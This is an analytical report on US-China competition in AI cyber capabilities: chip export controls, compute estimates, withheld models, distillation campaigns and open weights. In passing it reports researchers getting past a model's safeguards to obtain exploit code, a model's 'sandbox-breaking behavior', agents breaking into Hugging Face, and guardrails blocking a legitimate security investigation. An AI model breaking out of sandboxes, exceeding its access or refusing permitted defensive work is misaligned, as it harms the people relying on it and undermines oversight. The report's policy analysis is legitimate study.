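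ChinaTalk reached its figure by adding up about 1.03 million H100-equivalents rented abroad, 0.90 million made in China, 0.46 million bought legally and 0.45 million smuggled in. A colleague who separately estimated the total from demand got nearly the same result, but both warn that the true figure could be quite different. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Its estimate for smuggling is higher than ChinaTalk's, at 0.66 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 0.29 million to 1.6 million.

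China is much further behind in making new chips than in how many it already has. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese producer, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate of Huawei's production as 1–2% of all American production. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one.

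Chinese laboratories also have less money than their American rivals, so they couldn't buy as many chips even if Washington lifted every export control. In testimony to Congress in April, Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Qian adds that cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips but doesn't make up for the advanced ones it lacks.

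### The controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Since November 2023 it has also required a licence to sell them to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, clarified this requirement in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese developers rented them in data centres in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia.

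The rule that took effect on 19 November targets this renting. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, and linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

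Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that BIS will decide each case separately, so nobody yet knows how much renting will continue. Some Chinese companies are looking for capacity in Europe and the United States through local firms with no obvious ties to China. SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access.

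Direct sales have dwindled too. The United States still allows Nvidia to sell vetted Chinese customers some older chips, including the H200, but not its Blackwell and Rubin generations. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in one quarter, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. Smuggling continues. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips.

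### What Chinese developers say limits them

Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of compute. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of Tencent's next models.

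*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters article in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. The new rule could push the release into 2027, but the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. If Chinese progress slows next year, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown is due to chips.

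Both companies may find substitutes. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. DeepSeek is training its next flagship on Huawei chips, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. If it succeeds, the controls will have less effect on what China can train, although Huawei will still have to make enough chips.

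### The argument that compute decides

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the most direct case for compute. It argues that for more than a decade most gains in AI have come from using more compute, and that talent, data and better algorithms are of little use without enough of it. Better algorithms multiply the value of the chips a developer already has, but finding those algorithms takes many experiments, which also need chips. As AI models do more of the research themselves, the developer with more chips should improve faster still. The paper estimates that tighter controls and an end to distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

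Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, so it would profit from rules that weaken them. Nvidia, which has argued for selling chips to China, has the opposite interest. Anthropic's explanation for why China is only months behind is also hard to test. It attributes the short lag largely to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. All three occur, so almost any short lag would be consistent with the claim that compute is decisive.

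Zhou argues, however, that good engineering can replace a good deal of compute in security systems, and Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of its new architecture. The strongest example is GLM-5.3, which more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score. Z.ai says it did this without a new base model. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes an education technology founder as saying that companies training models for one field "don't need very high-end computing power", though his field is not security.

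Anthropic has a good answer to part of this objection, because a leader with ten times the chips can adopt an efficient design too. Efficient engineering closes the gap only if the follower knows something the leader doesn't, or if extra compute no longer helps the leader much.

But Anthropic's argument about experiments also suggests an advantage for followers. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A follower that knows which approach worked can skip many of the failed experiments, so it may need much less compute to copy a result than the leader needed to find it.

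### The catch-up arithmetic

Suppose the leader trains a model using an amount of compute C. Training methods improve, and each year the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor g. After t years it is:

C ÷ g^t

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match that model once g^t reaches 10, which takes:

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

A tenth is a round figure, but reasonable given the one-to-seven ratio between the countries. Estimates of g vary widely. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 3. In December 2025, Epoch AI put g at about 6, while the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, an American AI safety non-profit, put it between 16 and 60.

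| g | Delay if the follower's compute stays fixed | Delay if it quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 11 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 | just under 7 months | 5 months |

The right-hand column accounts for the follower buying or renting more chips while it waits. OpenAI achieved fourfold growth a year in 2024 and 2025, so assuming the same rate for a Chinese developer is probably generous.

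The most careful of these estimates, by Ho and colleagues, has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which implies a delay of 17 to 47 months with fixed compute. It is based on how well models released up to 2023 predict text, before reinforcement learning became so important. The later estimates cover newer models, but they range from 6 to 60 depending on the method. None of the estimates is based on tests of hacking.

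Anthropic's forecast fits the middle of this range. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China under tighter controls. With fixed compute, a 12-month lead would require g to be about 11, and a 24-month lead would require it to be about 3.3.

### Why the measured lag is shorter

Testers found lags of four to seven months on cyber tasks. With fixed compute, only the highest estimate of g gives a delay that short.

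The gap in compute for a single training run may be smaller than the tenfold gap in national totals. Those totals include chips that serve customers, which accounted for about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A Chinese laboratory that concentrates its chips on one training run could therefore come much closer to the leader's run than the totals suggest. If g is 3, a seven-month delay implies that the follower has just over half the leader's compute, and if g is 6, about a third. Rented chips probably helped narrow the gap. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs because of the distance, but the chips only need to be close to each other and can be far from the developer. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train flagship models in Southeast Asia.

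Efficiency may also improve faster in security work than in AI generally. Exploit work suits reinforcement learning unusually well, and GLM-5.3 came out only two months after GLM-5.2.

The follower can also train on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation, and so get some of the benefit of the leader's compute without having that compute itself. Researchers who calculate g by finding later models that match an earlier one with less compute will count distillation as efficiency unless they can separate the two. The highest values of g may therefore reflect how fast a follower can copy, and would fall if the leaders managed to stop the copying.

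The lags alone can't show which explanation is right, because a modest compute gap with slow efficiency gains produces the same lag as a large gap with fast gains. To find out, researchers would need to know how much compute was used to train GLM-5.3 and the American models it matched.

### Reaching a level and drawing level

The formula gives the time a follower needs to reach one fixed capability, such as that of Mythos Preview in April, but the leader keeps improving during that time. If both sides' compute quadruples each year and g is 3, the follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, so it stays 11 months behind.

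Faster efficiency gains shorten this delay but don't change the ratio. If g is 60, the delay is five months. To catch up, the follower has to increase its compute faster than the leader does or find methods the leader lacks.

The November rule has the opposite effect. If g is 3, the leader's compute keeps quadrupling and the follower's stops growing, the lag increases from 11 months to about 18 within a year. The follower still improves threefold that year, so it keeps reaching capabilities that were once at the frontier, including any that are already dangerous.

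## Withheld models, distillation and open weights

Chip controls limit what a country can train. In 2026 American companies and officials also limited who could use finished models. Anyone shut out of a model can't use it or train their own models on its outputs. They can still build a similar model if they have the chips, data and skilled people.

### The restrictions of 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source projects. Anthropic wanted to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but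 first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful requests. Anthropic had also built in restrictions meant to keep Chinese laboratories out. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the strongest protest came from Western researchers and that the company soon made concessions.

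Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both versions off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). More than 100 American institutions got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days.

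The order was legally new. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had advised for years that using software remotely is not an export. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

It's doubtful that the incident behind the order justified it. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models and found that several, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order kept from foreigners something that a Chinese company already offered. However, Anthropic had an interest in playing the incident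 down, and its tests don't address officials' reported fear, mentioned by Engadget, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

OpenAI chose a narrower restriction for GPT-6 Astra in September. The public can use the model, but organisations must register before using it for exploit work. The public version also refused to work on many of the protected programs in Spence and colleagues' reverse-engineering test.

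Z.ai's restriction was the shortest. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. During that time, Axios reports, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public.

| Restriction | Who lost the use of it | Who lost its outputs as training data |
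|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | everyone outside Project Glasswing | rival developers outside the programme |
| Fable 5, 12–30 June | everyone | all rival developers, for 18 days |
| Mythos 5, from 12 June | its few partners, with US organisations the first to return | hardly anyone, since few had access before |
| GPT-6 Astra, exploit work only | unregistered users | rivals lost exploit work and kept the rest |
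| GLM-5.3's weights, two weeks | everyone except selected partners | the same people, for two weeks |

Anthropic has since relaxed its own limits. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three access tiers that security teams can apply for, and Glasswing members move into one of them. In November the company released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, again two versions of one model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product. Mythos 5.2 also costs less than a third of what Glasswing partners were due to pay for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out.

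By November, Anthropic was selling the public the same underlying model that it gave to vetted defenders, with classifiers blocking certain uses. The protection against misuse is only as good as the classifiers. Selling the model publicly also gives rivals a new chance to collect its answers on everything the classifiers allow, such as ordinary programming.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer collects a large set of tasks, sends them to the teacher and saves its answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. After discarding the bad answers, it trains the student to predict the rest, token by token. If the student gives probability q₁ to the first token of the teacher's answer, q₂ to the second and so on, training adjusts its parameters to reduce:

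loss = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ)

A token to which the student assigned a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it assigned 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher produced tokens to which the student had assigned a low probability.

Distillation here is the same imitation training that developers of specialised models use, but the teacher model belongs to someone else. A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, by generating practice tasks or grading the student model's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. A student that continues reinforcement learning without its teacher can surpass it.

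Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The laboratories accept distillation as a method but object when rivals distil their models secretly and without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says Chinese laboratories get access through resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts.

A distiller still needs a base model and enough chips to train the student. Anthropic argues that chip controls and limits on distillation reinforce each other, because a laboratory with fewer chips can make less use of the outputs it collects.

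### The accusations

In 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its own models in February 2026, and Alibaba in June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, as one of them.

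These are the largest figures, all from Anthropic. The two periods for Alibaba overlap.

| Accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed in February | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | disclosed in February | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | disclosed in February | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
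| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |

Alibaba's average rose from about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first period to 1.6 million in the second. Either the campaign grew or Anthropic got better at recognising it.

Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs, The Decoder reports. An American intelligence advisory named six Chinese firms, and The Next Web says Beijing rejected the advisory's claims.

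Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. The company competes with the labs it accuses and supports export controls that would hurt them. However, an essay on the legal site Lawfare notes that Google and OpenAI made similar complaints in February, and it seems unlikely that all three invented the problem.

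The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model learned. CTF-Dojo improved its models with only 486 recorded runs, because every run was a confirmed success on the kind of task the models were meant to learn, whereas millions of ordinary conversations might teach them less. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build software for developing Alibaba's own models, which is a different kind of help from distillation.

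The timing weakens Kratsios's charge against Moonshot but doesn't rule it out. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. At Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Moonshot could have collected about 9 million in those three days, and Anthropic says MiniMax once moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. But Moonshot must have begun K3's general training well before June, so Fable 5 could have affected only the last stages.

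In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods cut the harvested data by 90 to 99%. A cut of that size would reduce Alibaba's three-month total to between about 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges, and the higher figure is more than Anthropic gave for MiniMax in February. Anthropic also says it got large gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so even a large cut may leave a distiller with enough data.

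Some evidence suggests that the defences work. Better protection against distillation was reportedly one reason Z.ai's next large model was late. But distillers adapt quickly. Anthropic says that after it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to another pool.

### Whether distillation explains Kimi K3's weakness

Kimi K3 does well on general tests but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain both results. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, the training data would have included many examples of programming and general reasoning but few of exploit work, because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for it.

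If this is right, classifiers do more than prevent misuse. They also keep exploit skills out of the training data that rivals can collect.

Anthropic, however, reports from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about cyber work, because general reasoning carries over. This agrees with the scaling view that exploit work draws mostly on general skills. The finding also supports Anthropic's case for a crackdown on distillation, so it would be useful for another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

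A simpler explanation for K3's weakness is that the Claude models rivals could access were poor at building exploits for much of this period. Anthropic says Alibaba collected reasoning from Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Opus 4.6 was far behind Mythos Preview on every exploit test. A model trained on Opus 4.6's outputs would have learned little about building exploits even if no classifier had blocked any requests.

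GLM-5.3 also counts against The Decoder's explanation. Anthropic accuses its developer, Z.ai, of distillation too, yet the model builds exploits well, which Z.ai attributes to practice in environments the company built. Distillation and practice may work together, since a model that has learned better general reasoning from Claude may succeed just often enough for reinforcement learning to work. On this account, K3 is weak at exploits mainly because Moonshot gave it less practice, but no one can confirm that unless Moonshot describes its training.

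### Why rivals can still train their own

A rival can get all the main ingredients of a Mythos-class model without relying on Anthropic. Code, descriptions of flaws and practice material are publicly available, and a program can check whether an attempt worked, so the rival doesn't need a better model to grade it.

The announcement also helped rivals. Anthropic revealed that such a model was possible, and that its skill had come from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Some laboratories will have learned that they didn't need a special programme for exploits and could do more of what they were already doing. To avoid giving this hint, a company would have to keep the model secret, but then it couldn't explain to defenders why they should hurry.

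Withholding a model prevents rivals from using it for their own AI research. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic went further with Fable 5.2, which is publicly available, by deliberately limiting the model's gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better model architectures. Rivals can still do that research with their own people and models, but more slowly.

### What happened in 2026

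Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview in 2026 resembles a natural experiment in how long other developers take to match a withheld model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. GLM-5.3 followed about four months after the announcement and nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's ExploitBench runs.

GPT-5.5 is the easier case to interpret. OpenAI had plenty of chips, was not among the named Glasswing partners, and must have started training the model before April. Withholding Mythos Preview could not stop a well-equipped rival that was already developing a similar model, but this case doesn't show whether it could stop a rival that is short of chips.

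The four months between Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August cannot show how Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos affected Chinese laboratories. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, Chinese laboratories might have distilled it and matched it by June, in which case the restriction delayed them by two months. Z.ai might instead have released GLM-5.3 on the same day, because its practice environments had nothing to do with Mythos. Or it might have taken longer, if the restriction had persuaded it to hurry.

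Chip controls were in force and distillation was under way throughout the same period. A shortage of chips would have slowed Z.ai down, while distilling other Claude models would have sped it up, so a four-month delay could be the net result of two large, opposing effects. Withholding also became less effective once GPT-5.5 was on sale, because a rival could then study a model nearly as strong as the one Anthropic was withholding.

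China may also have caught up earlier than the public record shows. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that Chinese groups may well have very good models that they keep private. If so, the Chinese state might have had such a model before GLM-5.3's public release.

A slightly better test would compare how far the same Chinese models lag in exploit work and in ordinary programming. Classifiers block exploit work far more than programming, so if limits on outputs slow rivals down, the lag should be larger for exploits. So far, CAISI has found GLM-5.2 less far behind in cyber work than in general, while Epoch AI's figures for later models suggest the opposite. Even a clear result could instead reflect how much Chinese developers chose to train their models on each skill.

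### Time for defenders, and its price

The best argument for restriction is that defenders used the time it gave them. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They had 129 days between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 in which no open-weight model could build exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview.

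However, Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A flaw still unrepaired when the head start ends is as dangerous as it was when it began, and a repair protects users only once they install it.

A single search also does not find every flaw. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, so defenders who had a head start with April's model need another head start each time a stronger model appears.

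The head start also went to few organisations. About 200 had or expected access in June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need it. The benefit extends beyond the partners, because they maintain software that many others use. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

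Safeguards can also block defenders. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but Axios reports that their guardrails blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigators have to handle the attacker's code, and a classifier can easily mistake this work for an attack.

Critics also argue that restriction encourages other countries to build the systems they cannot buy. 360 presented its system as an answer to Mythos, and Axios concludes that every move to protect the American lead gives rivals another reason to find a way round it. The reasoning is sound, but the effect of restriction is hard to measure because China had been trying to reduce its dependence on American technology for years before Mythos existed, and 360 had a commercial reason to compare its system with the most famous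 model at the time.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company that can train a leading model, so they depend on what others sell or give away. In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* passes on the Financial Times' list of countries, which comes from a person familiar with the matter:

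- Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, all members of the Five Eyes alliance
- France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden, from the European Union
- Switzerland, India, Japan and South Korea

That covers seven of the EU's 27 members and no country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The access went to individual organisations, such as power companies and software makers, so a ministry in a covered country may not have received it.

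The June order showed how insecure this access was. Ten days after the expansion, the US government barred every foreign person from Mythos 5, including those from allied countries. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says its other models were unaffected, which would have left foreign partners with Mythos Preview. But American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for partners abroad, who could do nothing to speed this up.

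Britain has no leading developer of its own in this field apart from Google DeepMind's London operations. It is still in a better position than most countries because companies give AISI their models to test before release, so its government knows early what is coming. That early knowledge does not mean it can use the models to repair a national power grid.

Japan's Sakana AI sells Fugu Ultra, a system that switches between publicly available models, and advertises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Axios reports. The system can turn to another supplier if one becomes unavailable, which would have helped in June, when the US government restricted a single company's newest models. It would help much less if the government restricted all American models, because Fugu Ultra relies on American laboratories' work. Sakana's comparison of the system with Mythos also isn't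 based on hacking tests.

Italy's Domyn is trying to build its own frontier open-source model through its Europa project, which is meant to cover all 24 official EU languages. Domyn also worked with Nvidia on Colosseum, billed as Europe's largest AI supercomputer. The model would make Europe less dependent on foreign developers in general, but Domyn's announcement, as Axios describes it, does not mention security work.

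Europe has smaller-scale specialised security systems. Alias Robotics, the Spanish firm behind the four-scaffold experiment described earlier, has its own model and scaffold. Judging by that experiment, they are useful tools but far from equivalent to Mythos.

For now, open weights are the more practical option. A government or company can run GLM-5.3 on its own servers and train it further on its own data, and no foreign official can switch it off. Tenzai's contest victory with Z.ai's models shows how much a good team can do with them. A country that took this route would rely on a Chinese model for its security, which some governments will refuse to do, but it could keep the model if relations with China broke down.

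### If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, and their developers could stop releasing the weights. They might keep a valuable model for paying customers, or the Chinese government might decide that exploit skills are too useful to give away. Z.ai's two-week delay and its programme for selected security partners already resemble the American approach in a small way. In the United States, the Trump administration seems to be considering how to regulate open models, according to Axios.

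If new releases stopped, attackers and defenders would still have their copies of the models already released, and they could improve them with post-training or better scaffolds. Z.ai more than tripled its model's ExploitGym successes through post-training, and others could try the same on the released weights.

But countries that depend on open weights would fall further behind the leaders every month. If the length of cyber task that leading models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about sixfold in a year. To keep up, a country still using GLM-5.3 in August 2027 would have had to make most of that improvement itself, unless another developer had released a better open-weight model.

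The loss would affect some groups more than others. 360 could presumably still license a Chinese base model, and the Chinese state would still have access to the newest ones. But smaller criminal groups would lose future models that nobody can monitor or withdraw, as would independent researchers and companies like Hugging Face that turn to open models when closed ones refuse to help. Countries without a frontier developer would have to choose between access to American and Chinese models. Washington has already suspended access once, and Beijing could do so just as easily.
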